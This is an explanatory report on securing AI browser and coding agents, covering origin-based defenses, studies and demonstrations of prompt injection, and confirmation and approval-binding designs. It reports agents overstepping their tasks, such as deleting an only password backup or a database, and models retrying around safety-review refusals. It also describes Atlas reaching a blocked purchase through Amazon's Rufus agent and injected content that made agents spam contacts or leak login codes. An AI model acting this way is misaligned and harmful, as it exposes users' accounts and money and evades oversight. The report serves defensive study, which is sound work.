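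#### Applying the same rule to the agent

Wang and colleagues also built a defense, SOPGuard, which extends the same-origin policy to what the agent writes:

1. When the agent reads data from a page, the software labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the model produces new text from that data, such as a summary, the label carries over to the text.
3. Before the agent writes anything into a page, the software compares the label with that page's origin.
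4. If they differ, the software stops and asks the user.

In the paper's tests, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero and slowed the browser by 2% to 6%. The zero-violation result depends on the user's decision at the last step, because the transfer goes ahead if the user approves it.

*SPIDES* (2026) argues that a website's origin is also an imperfect guide to whether a transfer is safe. Many useful tasks move harmless data between sites, and SOPGuard interrupts them. But if a malicious direct message on a social network told the agent to copy a user's private recovery email address into that user's public profile, SOPGuard would not interrupt the transfer, because the origin stays the same. A stricter system would have to track which information is private and which text came from strangers, even within one site.

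Letting an agent read private pages also creates a privacy risk that rules about what it may write cannot prevent. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that data sent to a model on an outside company's servers leaves the user's control entirely. Limiting what the agent reads therefore protects privacy even without an attacker.

### The Washington study of seven browsers

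Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests by hand in late January and early February 2026. They built websites on two domains and checked whether each agent could read content from one site embedded in the other, read other tabs, and type into a page. They also told each agent to do whatever the page instructed. This is a very easy form of prompt injection, because the user has endorsed the instructions in advance.

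| Browser or agent | Reads embedded content from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Follows instructions on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | After permission to switch to agent mode | After the same permission |
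| Brave, Edge and Firefox | No | No | No |

An attack works only if the agent can read private content from another site, follow instructions on the attacker's page, and enter the content somewhere the attacker can collect it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this in Atlas's agent mode, where a page obtained content from a site embedded in it and an embedded page obtained content from the page around it.

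The second direction matters more in practice. Many sensitive sites either block other pages from embedding them, for the reasons given in the discussion of clickjacking, or load there without the user's login. But a webmail page might contain an advertisement from another company, and a malicious advertisement would then be on the same page as the user's messages.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet refused to follow the page's instructions, and the researchers did not try to develop more sophisticated ones. The study therefore showed only that the other conditions for the attack existed in these three products, not that the attack would succeed. This is still a serious weakness because, as the researchers conclude, the separation between websites in these products is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

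Two of the agents had abilities that would make a successful attack worse. Atlas in agent mode and Claude in Chrome could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude in Chrome could also run its own code inside a page, including in content embedded from another site. The more limited browsers were generally safer, but not on every measure. Edge ignored embedded content, but its agent was the only one that read tabs from different sites without asking.

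The researchers gave the companies more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to press. According to a later University of Washington account, Perplexity also declined the report. Microsoft, whose browser was among the seven, helped fund the research through gifts.

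The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. The study's website advises only caution, especially with Claude in Chrome because it can run code in pages. Both recommendations date from the spring, and Atlas has since shut down.

### What Zenity demonstrated

On August 5, 2026, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, the security company Zenity presented attacks on Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Comet, Chrome with Gemini, and Edge with Copilot. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, an attacker could plant the malicious content in an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the user did not have to click anything. The user only had to give the agent an ordinary task that exposed it to that content.

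Several of the demonstrations turned on authority that the task did not need:

- **Messages from a logged-in account.** A user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. The agent then opened the user's WhatsApp session and messaged every contact. WhatsApp itself had no flaw, as Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* explains.
- **One-time codes in email.** Zenity had Claude in Chrome watch a Gmail inbox for login codes and pass them to the attacker, who could then take over accounts on Slack and X, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. A second login step adds little protection if the agent can read the code.
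- **A purchase through a second agent.** Atlas's protections stopped it from completing an order on Amazon. Atlas then asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, which completed the order.

Reports differ on the details of the purchase. Gulf News describes a tablet that Atlas had already put in the basket, while SC Media describes a cheap order that Rufus changed to an Xbox. In both versions, the restriction applied to Atlas and not to the Amazon account. A spending limit on the payment card would have applied no matter which agent placed the order.

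SC Media reports that Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every flaw Zenity reported to it. Perplexity fixed a flaw that exposed files on the user's computer and, according to a Zenity press release from March, a problem that allowed attacks on password managers. Anthropic classified the findings it received as "informative", and OpenAI acknowledged its report. SecurityWeek described the flaws in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products as still unpatched. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now covered browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. Some companies said they could not reproduce certain flaws, already knew about them or did not consider them worth fixing.

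Zenity, which recently raised $125 million, sells products that secure AI agents, so it benefits if companies consider agents dangerous. Its demonstrations are still useful evidence that these actions were possible, particularly where a company responded with a fix. They do not show how often such attacks succeed or which browser is safest. Gulf News reports that the researchers found Atlas's protections the most robust, while SC Media judges that only Chrome with Gemini did well.

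### Agents that exceed the task without an attacker

Over-delegation also matters when nobody is attacking, because an agent may finish the task and do something else that the user never authorized. The best measurements of this come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the request does not authorize it, even implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a place on a predefined list of sensitive locations. In one example, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted everything when running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

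In tests of four coding agents on 500 such scenarios, the choice of agent software made more difference than the choice of model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue, took an overeager action in 1.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for Claude Code. Asking did not seem to reduce useful work, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks across the models tested and Claude Code completed 69.9%. The comparison is not quite even, because the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

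Stating the limits in the request reduced overeager behavior, but by an uncertain amount. In a selected set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 3.9% of runs when the request spelled out what the user had authorized and in 15.8% when it did not. With another model, GLM-4.6, the difference was 17.1 percentage points in that set but 2.6 points when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios.

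The true rates are probably somewhat lower than the reported ones. In a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer agreed with only 76% of the cases that the automatic rules flagged, and found none that the rules had missed. The tests also ran with permission gates disabled, so they do not show how the products behave when a check can block an action. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, found overeager behavior in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but it searched for scenarios that would elicit it. It is also not fully independent confirmation, because both papers have a corresponding author at the company Quantstamp.

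These rates should not be applied to agents that work through a screen, because those agents take different actions, some of which are harder to undo. A sent email, for example, cannot be reliably recalled, whereas a developer can often restore a deleted file from a backup. There does not yet appear to be a comparable benchmark for graphical interfaces.

The closest evidence comes from a small part of Wang and colleagues' study in which there was no attacker. They asked BrowserOS to summarize a page and write the summary into a text box on it. The page contained an embedded page from another site with private information, and the agent copied some of that information in every run. They observed no such transfers when the two pages were separate. The first result is arguably not overreach, because the user had asked for a summary of the whole page, but it does show that an agent might not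 treat embedded content as belonging to someone else.

Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which a coding agent erased the main database and its backup. Whatever led the agent to do so, it could erase the backup only because it had access to it. Limiting a computer-use agent's authority should likewise reduce the harm from both mistakes and attacks, and the person setting the limits does not need to predict which will occur.

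### How to limit the agent's authority

Researchers have tested few of the following measures with computer-use agents. The case for them is that each makes certain actions impossible, so they are most reliable when something outside the model enforces them. An instruction such as "spend no more than $300" is still worth including, but a misled agent can ignore it. In SC Media's report, Zenity cofounder Michael Bargury makes the same distinction between "soft" guardrails that tell a model what not to do and "hard" boundaries in code.

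1. **Work logged out where possible.** Comparing prices or reading public pages requires no account. A malicious page can still mislead the agent, but there is no session for it to misuse.
2. **Use a separate browser profile.** A profile has its own cookies, so the agent reaches only the accounts the user logs in to there. Logging in to a shop through a Google account can undo much of this benefit, because it may leave the whole Google account, including email, open in the profile. An agent that controls the whole desktop could simply open the user's normal browser, so it needs a separate computer account or virtual machine.
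3. **Permit only the necessary sites.** The browser or the program that executes the agent's clicks should enforce the list. An online purchase may also need pages from a payment company and the buyer's bank. The list cannot filter hostile reviews or messages on a permitted site.
4. **Give read-only access when the task only requires reading.** A normal session does not separate reading from writing, so the service has to provide a viewer account or a token with limited permissions. Reading can still be dangerous, as the login codes in Zenity's demonstration show. Email should be off limits unless the task requires it.
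5. **Cap spending at the card or bank.** The cap should cover total spending, since a limit on each order does not prevent ten orders. It also fails if the shop account has another saved card, a gift balance or permission to buy on credit.
6. **Make access expire.** A token can expire automatically after the task. In a browser, the user usually has to log out, because closing a tab leaves the session active. Very short limits can interrupt a long task halfway through.
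7. **Require a new login for sensitive actions.** Payments, password changes and new delivery addresses are good candidates. The login should use something the agent cannot reach, such as a physical security key or a phone, and it should authorize one action. If it instead unlocks the account for an hour, the agent has that authority for an hour.

A new login shows that the user is present, but not that they understood what they were authorizing. The sections on confirmation address that problem.

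Setting these limits takes effort, and people are likely to skip it for small tasks. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2026), a study described by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, used people's decisions to train a model to predict which permissions a user would grant. This could reduce the work, but a wrong prediction could give the agent access that the user never considered.

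### Restricting which sites Chrome's agent can reach

In a December 2025 post, *Architecting security for agentic capabilities in Chrome*, Google described a design centered on Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to sites (origins) related to the current task. If Dana asked the agent to order a chair, the set might include the office-supply shop and its payment provider but leave out her email and the company's files.

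The same-origin policy separates sites from one another but doesn't limit how many of them an agent can visit. An origin set adds that limit without requiring the user to list the allowed sites. If Dana's inbox was outside the set, a page that tried to send the agent there would fail, even if the model followed the page's instructions.

The protection depends on who or what decides that a site is relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that it is unclear how Chrome makes this decision and how well the method resists malicious input. If a hostile page could cause Chrome to classify the inbox as relevant to buying a chair, the restriction would fail against the kind of attack it is meant to stop. Some tasks also require the inbox, for instance to find a discount code, and a hostile page could then exploit the agent's legitimate access.

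In their tests, which took place after Google published the design, Chrome's agent still read embedded content from another site. Chrome may have treated everything on the user's current page as relevant, so this does not prove that the restriction failed. But it does mean that an origin set might not protect a webmail page from a malicious advertisement inside it. Zenity's researchers eventually got Chrome's agent to open a malicious address, though with difficulty. They also got it to delete rented servers in an Amazon Web Services account. The published reports do not establish whether origin sets were active in Zenity's tests.

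### One purchase under full and limited authority

Suppose Dana's company card has $8,000 of available credit. In the first version of the chair order, the agent works in her everyday browser. In the second, Dana creates a separate browser profile and logs in to a new shop account whose only payment method is a virtual card. She gives the card a total limit of $330, which covers the chair, tax and delivery, and sets it to expire that night. The browser can open only the shop and its payment pages.

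| | Full authority | Limited authority |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible charge to the card | $8,000 | $330 |
| Other accounts at risk | Email, company files and any account whose password her email can reset | None through the browser profile |
| Data at risk | Everything Dana can read in those accounts | The order, the delivery address and whatever she told the agent |
| An order for the $480 chair | Goes through | The card declines it |
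| Finding a discount code in her email | Works | Does not work |
| Comparing prices at other shops | Works | Does not work |
| Adding the delivery to her calendar | Works | Does not work |
| Arranging a return next week | Works | Dana has to do it or grant access again |

The limits reduce the largest card charge by about 96%. The change in the second row may matter more, because the total loss under full authority could exceed $8,000. An attacker who gained control of Dana's email could reach other accounts and other people's money.

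Limiting the agent's authority does not guarantee a good purchase. The agent could still buy an uncomfortable chair for $300 or accept a preselected $30 delivery option that Dana did not want. The cap also has to leave room for tax and shipping, which a dishonest shop can use for extra charges.

Dana can recover one of the lost functions by splitting the task between two agents. The first is logged out and compares prices across many shops. It is most likely to meet hostile pages at this stage, but it has no account to misuse. Dana looks at its suggestion and chooses a chair. She then gives only the product name and the maximum price to a second agent, which runs in the limited profile with a new conversation. She should not pass on the first agent's full notes, because they could contain malicious instructions from a page it visited.

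For a single chair, Dana might spend longer on this setup than she would buying the chair herself. The setup makes more sense for an employer that places such orders every week, since it can reuse the profile and the shop account and only needs to renew the card. For an occasional purchase, Dana could let the logged-out agent do the research and then pay for the chair in her own browser.

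## Deciding when the agent must ask for confirmation

An agent has to keep the authority its task depends on. It cannot order a chair, for example, unless it can pay for one. Requiring confirmation lets the agent keep that authority, but a person must approve each use of it. Approving every click would take longer than doing the task by hand, so only a few actions should need approval. The agent's own model or a separate classifier can select them, or a fixed rule outside the model can pause every action of a certain kind until a person approves it.

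### Three ways to trigger a confirmation

#### The model's own judgment

In this design, the model receives a written policy on which actions need approval, and it decides at each step whether the next action is one of them. If it is, the model writes a question to the user instead of taking the action. In an example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a user asked Operator to delete every email under a label for GitHub notifications. Operator selected the emails, then asked whether it should proceed.

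A model can decide whether an action needs confirmation even if nobody listed that action in advance. A "Submit" button might send a newsletter sign-up or a mortgage application, and the model can usually infer which from the rest of the page. It can therefore trigger fewer confirmation requests than a rule that stops the agent at every "Submit" button.

The weakness is that nothing stops the action if the model doesn't ask. The blog-page test showed that one misleading screen can lead the model both to click the wrong thing and to decide not to ask. Jones and colleagues add that a model may judge the same action differently from one session to the next, and that its caution competes with its training to be helpful.

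#### A separate classifier

A classifier checks each proposed action before it runs and can allow it, block it or hold it for the user to confirm. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes one that checks every action, in addition to the screening of incoming content. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a restricted area, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar.

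Like the agent's model, a classifier can handle unforeseen actions, and an attacker has to get past both. But the two can make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Anthropic's action check has access to the latest screenshot, which helps it interpret a button marked "Confirm" but also exposes it to whatever a hostile page displays.

The hardest cases are when the action is ordinary and only the permission is missing. OpenAI tested Auto-review on recordings from dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026. To create disallowed actions, it edited recordings of employees' agents, for example by deleting the part of a user's message that had permitted the action. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorized than in the other categories. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to measure how often Auto-review refused them, because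 a reviewer that refused everything would catch every disallowed action but be useless.

A check should also cover other ways of reaching the same result, because agents sometimes try to get around a block. In a test without OpenAI's other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an Auto-review refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an access-denied error, Sol tried to work around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes.

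#### A fixed rule outside the model

A fixed rule is ordinary code that blocks a class of actions until someone approves them. It might hold every payment, whatever the model believes about it, so a web page that misleads the model cannot remove the need for approval. Jones and colleagues favor letting the model flag an action as risky while a deterministic check outside the model controls whether the action runs.

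The difficulty is recognizing the action. A click requested at screen coordinates could open a menu or spend $480. A rule has several possible clues, each with its own gaps:

- **The website.** Pausing every action on a bank's site is easy to enforce. It also interrupts harmless reading, and it misses payments on any site not on the list.
- **The element under the click.** The program that executes clicks can often look up a button's label and the form to which it belongs. But the page's author chooses the label, and the button that completes an order might just read "Continue".
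- **The outgoing request.** A browser could hold any request to a known payment company, which might have stopped the hidden form on the blog page. A shop that already has the customer's card may send the order only to its own server, where it looks like other traffic.
- **The service that carries out the action.** A bank knows when it has received a payment instruction and can demand approval at that point. The agent's maker cannot add this check to other companies' services.

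The methods work best together. Fixed rules suit actions that are easy to recognize and have serious consequences, and a model or classifier can look for risks that the rules miss. The model may add confirmations but must not cancel one that a rule requires.

### What the makers require

#### OpenAI

OpenAI puts much of its confirmation policy in text that the model reads. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model to follow both a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions and a policy that developers can configure. In both ChatGPT and the developer version, the policy is part of the system message, the instructions that the model receives before the user's request, so OpenAI can correct it quickly without retraining the model. Developers can also loosen it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4, it presented custom confirmation policies as a way to suit different levels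 of risk tolerance.

The policy for GPT-6 Astra requires approval before actions such as purchases and certain communications. OpenAI wrote a separate policy for dots, which work for long periods without supervision, and gave it higher priority than in Codex. Early testing had found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. Changes to the policy reduced these weaknesses in the scenarios that OpenAI retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

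OpenAI's earlier products also required the user to watch during some tasks. On sites such as email services, Operator's "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar rule, which applied for the rest of the task once the agent entered a sensitive context such as a logged-in bank account. Watch mode had the advantage of not needing to recognize each risky click, but it could detect only whether the user was present and active, not whether they were paying attention.

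OpenAI trained these products to refuse some tasks outright, including stock trades in Operator and transfers between financial accounts in ChatGPT agent. The models do not refuse every time, either. In a test of high-stakes financial tasks, ChatGPT agent refused 89% and the later version of Operator refused 98%. Other safeguards might still have stopped the 11% that ChatGPT agent did not refuse.

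#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes that determine how often the user has to approve an action.

| Mode | Before an action runs |
|---|---|
| Manually approve (formerly "Ask before acting") | The user approves each action, or in the older side panel approves a plan and then any sensitive actions |
| Automatically approve | Claude's safety check reviews the action and blocks it or asks the user if it seems unsafe |
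| Skip all approvals (formerly "Act without asking") | Claude does not pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically |

Automatic approval is the default in the newer Cowork side panel. If the safety check blocks an action, Claude either tries a safer approach or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about each step. The extra checking uses more of the user's allowance. In manual mode, users can reduce the number of confirmation requests by allowing all actions on a website, but Claude still asks before downloads, authorizations and the entry of potentially sensitive information.

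In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter potentially sensitive information. Anthropic also prohibits it from making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting messages or files, and trading investments, among other things. These prohibitions apply even if the user approves the action in manual mode.

Anthropic does not explain whether the model or fixed software enforces these limits. This matters most in the mode that skips approvals, where no automatic check is made but some actions supposedly still require permission. At least one prohibition, on completing instructions from emails or web content, seems to require a model's judgment, because enforcing it involves working out whose instruction the agent is following. The guides also conflict on sensitive data. The permissions guide allows Claude to enter it with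 approval, but the safety guide prohibits this. A company that relies on either limit should test it.

The policy has changed since the extension's launch in 2025, when Anthropic listed purchasing and publishing among the actions that needed confirmation. Purchases are now prohibited, but publishing does not appear on the permissions guide's list of actions that always need approval. In automatic mode, the safety check apparently determines whether Claude can publish a social media post without asking. For tasks that involve money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic advises users to stay close and review Claude's work, or to consider manual mode. This is advice and, unlike OpenAI's watch mode, does not pause the agent.

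#### Google

Google's auto browse requires approval before the agent logs in through Google's password manager and before it makes a purchase. The login approval can have a clear technical trigger, because the browser controls the password manager and can detect when the agent requests a saved password. The purchase approval is harder to trigger reliably, because the agent may be on an unfamiliar shop's page.

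### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI measures confirmations by recall, the share of actions needing approval for which the agent actually asked:

recall = actions that needed approval and received a request / all actions that needed approval

For the original Operator, OpenAI reported an average recall of 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI reran the test when it replaced Operator's model with a version of o3, a reasoning model, and reported 94%. The latest comparable figures are for GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

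| System | General confirmations | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, original model | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Operator with o3 | 94% | 100% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

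The general rate has hardly changed, although the tests may have changed. OpenAI wrote that 91.0% was an underestimate for ChatGPT agent because many apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. The same document reports 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator, slightly lower than the figures in their own system cards. Differences of two or three points are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another.

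Even a small gap in recall matters when an agent takes many actions that need approval. If recall is 94% and misses are independent, an agent that takes ten such actions will ask about all of them only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). In practice, misses probably cluster in unfamiliar situations. The near-perfect rates for payments are reassuring because mistakes with payments can do some of the most harm, but the tests did not include pages designed to hide a payment.

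Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary confirmation requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. To compare two triggers fairly, a developer would need to know how many requests each one made for actions that did not need approval.

#### From asking to preventing harm

A confirmation prevents harm only if the person rejects the bad action. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 typical requests and found 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and an incorrect food order.

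OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by approximately 90%, but did not explain how it calculated this. If the agent asked about 92% of risky actions and mistakes were spread evenly among them, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes shown to them to achieve that reduction (0.90 / 0.92). That is a lot to assume, and a later section examines how often people notice a bad action.

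The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports outcomes instead of confirmation rates. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests both with and without the default confirmation policy for users.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
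|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half and its unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. Astra had much less to gain, because OpenAI had already trained it to be careful with consequential actions. Its rate of data exfiltration, in which private data leaves the user's control, did not improve. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these rates, so the small changes for Astra could be due to chance.

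The remaining unauthorized transactions are a reason to read the earlier 100% scores cautiously. The figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are different models and these tests were deliberately difficult. But an agent can ask before every payment in one test and still make unauthorized payments in another where the user's wishes are less clear. A written payment policy is useful alongside a rule enforced by the card or the browser, but it is a poor replacement for one.

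Neither of Anthropic's two guides gives a confirmation rate for Claude in Chrome.

### How triggers fail

Jones and colleagues describe three ways in which an agent can skip a confirmation it should have requested. They report observed cases but no rates, so their evidence shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are.

**The agent misjudges the action as harmless.** Deception caused this in the blog-page test, but it can also happen without deception. An agent might treat sharing a folder as routine office work without noticing that one of the people with access has left the company. A classifier with additional information, such as a list of current employees, could catch this, but a second model that reads only the same screen might not.

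**The model can conclude from context that it doesn't need approval.** A page might present a risky action as urgent or as part of what the user wanted, or the model might infer permission from an earlier approval. OpenAI's tests of dots suggest how permission can carry over from one task to another without an attacker. Each test had an initial task, several related tasks and a final one, and the limits of the agent's authority often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the runs had severe consequences. In a separate test where someone explicitly changed the agent's permissions, it passed all 17 cases.

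A fixed rule resists this failure if only a trusted record, such as an approval stored by the agent's software, counts as permission. A claim that the user has already agreed should not count if it comes from a web page or the model's own summary of the task.

**A sensitive result is split into harmless-looking steps.** Each step might fall below the threshold for approval even though the combined result does not. This can defeat a fixed rule as easily as a model. For example, several small orders can get around a limit on each order. The remedy is to check the combined effect or to require approval at the last step before the result takes effect. An agent can prepare a long message without approval if it has to ask before sending it, as long as the draft is not shared automatically while the agent types.

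### When the software doesn't know who clicked

Confirmation can also fail when the trigger works but the software accepts a click that no person made. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported a finding by Manifold Security that another browser extension could start one of nine preset tasks in Claude for Chrome, including one that reads the user's Gmail, because Claude's extension did not verify that a person had clicked. The user still had to approve the task in the mode then called "Ask before acting", but in "Act without asking" the task ran without a prompt.

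Manifold reported the flaw on May 21, and Anthropic acknowledged it the next day. Anthropic then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier one, which it said would stay open until the problem was completely fixed. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that eight later versions of the extension left the vulnerable code unchanged. The latest status in either account is from July 14, when The Hacker News reported no patch.

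The attack requires a malicious extension that can run code on Claude's website, so a hostile shop or email cannot carry it out alone. Neither account gives a result for the automatic mode that is now the default in the Cowork side panel. That mode's safety check might not help, because Anthropic wrote the tasks and they would look legitimate. An approval button needs the same protection as a button that starts a task, because if other software can press it, a confirmation doesn't show that the user agreed.

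### Choosing which actions need approval

OpenAI based its policy for Operator on how severe the harm from an action could be and how easily someone could reverse it. For an agent that sends messages and shares files, the recipient is worth considering separately, because an attachment that is harmless to send to a colleague may be a serious breach if it goes to a stranger.

A rough calculation can help with ordinary mistakes. Asking is worthwhile when

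p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, d is the probability that the person notices, L is the loss that they could not recover afterward, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose that 5% of an agent's chair orders are wrong, Dana would notice half of the wrong ones, and returning a chair costs $40. A confirmation then saves an average of $1 per order (0.05 × 0.5 × $40). If answering takes ten seconds and her time costs $36 an hour, the interruption costs 10 cents, so the agent should ask. When it only puts a chair in the basket, the loss is close to zero and a question would waste her time.

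Calculating risk from how often the agent normally makes mistakes is less useful against an attacker, who can choose a moment when the action is almost certain to be wrong. If the possible loss is large, the agent should have to ask for confirmation even when mistakes are normally rare. However, people give each request less attention when the agent asks often.

The table applies these considerations to Dana's office. The decisions are suggestions for a general-purpose agent, and an employer might reasonably choose differently.

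| Action | Can Dana undo it? | Possible cost | Recipient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read public product reviews | Nothing to undo | A little time | None | Proceed |
| Put a chair in the basket | Yes, at once | None until checkout | The shop | Proceed |
| Reply to a colleague about a meeting time | No, but she can send a correction | Minor confusion | A known colleague | Let the model or classifier decide |
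| Order a $300 chair | Usually, by returning it | Up to $300, or the return fee | A known shop | Always ask, with a spending cap on the card |
| Send a customer list to a new outside address | No | Privacy harm and possible legal costs | A stranger | Always ask, and show the address and the file |
| Permanently delete a folder | Only if there is a backup | Possibly months of work | None | Refuse, and move the folder to the trash instead |
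| Give an outsider access to company files | Access yes, copied files no | Everything in the shared files | An outside person | Always ask and require a new login |
| Transfer money to a new bank account | Often not | The full amount | An unfamiliar account | Refuse, and let Dana make the transfer |

For actions marked "always ask" in the table, a fixed rule should enforce the confirmation request. This is easiest if the agent has only one way to perform the action. For example, Dana's employer could block outgoing email from the agent's browser and provide a separate tool for sending messages. The tool would receive the recipient and attachment directly, without having to interpret a click. It could then send replies to colleagues without asking and hold anything addressed to a stranger until Dana confirms it.

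The agent can sometimes avoid asking for confirmation by choosing a reversible action that serves the same purpose, such as moving items to the trash instead of permanently deleting them. Dana then doesn't have to evaluate the riskier action. The agent can also save emails as drafts, so she can review and send them together at a convenient time instead of being interrupted for each one.

Some actions will fit more than one row. Renewing a software subscription, for example, might be both a small payment today and a commitment to pay for a year. The software should apply the strictest decision from the matching rows. If it cannot tell what a click on a payment or sharing page will do, it should hold the click and ask the user.

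## Making the confirmation describe the action that will run

A user who reads a confirmation request carefully can still authorize something harmful, because the request may describe one action while the software runs another. Many agents lack approval binding, a technical guarantee that the action they run is exactly the one the user approved.

### How the approval and the action come apart

A confirmation request may misdescribe the action because it often consists of the agent's own summary or a label copied from the page, and a hostile page can influence both. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attack known as Lies-in-the-Loop, which uses this influence to make a dangerous action look routine. A user who judges the description sensibly may then approve the dangerous action.

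The action may also change after the user approves it. In a test described in *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026), an administrator approved a mock transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. A user who wasn't authorized to approve transfers then substituted one of 2,000 units to a different destination, and the software executed it under the original approval. Kumar found this kind of failure in released versions of two products, one of them only in a particular configuration. A third product, the OpenAI Agents SDK, rejected the changed action.

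An approval can also cover more than the person saw, even without an attacker. In an example from *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a developer approves a command that saves changes to a project's history. The project contains a script that adds every edited file whenever this command runs. Claude Code runs the command exactly as approved, but the script also saves a file the developer meant to leave out. This happened in 9 of 20 runs. Wang set up the project for the test, so the rate is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

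Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about such failures, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what ran. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

### A "Save draft" button that sends money

In Irshad and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has one button, "Save draft", but clicking it submits hidden form fields that transfer 5,000 to a stranger. The table compares two ways of asking the user to confirm that click.

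| | Summary of the button's label | Verifiable Action Card |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Save draft | Transfer |
| Recipient | Not shown | The stranger's address |
| Amount | Not shown | 5,000 |
| Where the details came from | Not shown | The page, not the user's request |
| Warning | None | Elevated risk, with "Deny" as the default |

A careful user would probably approve the first request, since it matches what they asked for.

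Just before the agent submits anything, the browser's own code builds the confirmation card by inspecting the button and the form behind it. It reads the destination site, the recipient, the amount and any attached file, then compares the recipient and amount with what the user asked for. The browser displays the card in its own interface, where the page cannot cover or restyle it. After the user approves, the browser compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with the approved ones and cancels the action if they differ. This can catch a change that never appears on the screen, which re-checking the screen before a click would miss.

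Irshad and colleagues built the card into a working browser agent and tested it on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Summary of the label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

Simple rules stood in for real users. With the label summary, the simulated user refused only if the summary contained an alarming word, such as "delete" or "transfer", that was missing from the original request. With the card, it refused every action the card marked as elevated risk. The 0% therefore means the software flagged or cancelled every attack that got that far. It does not measure whether people would heed the warning.

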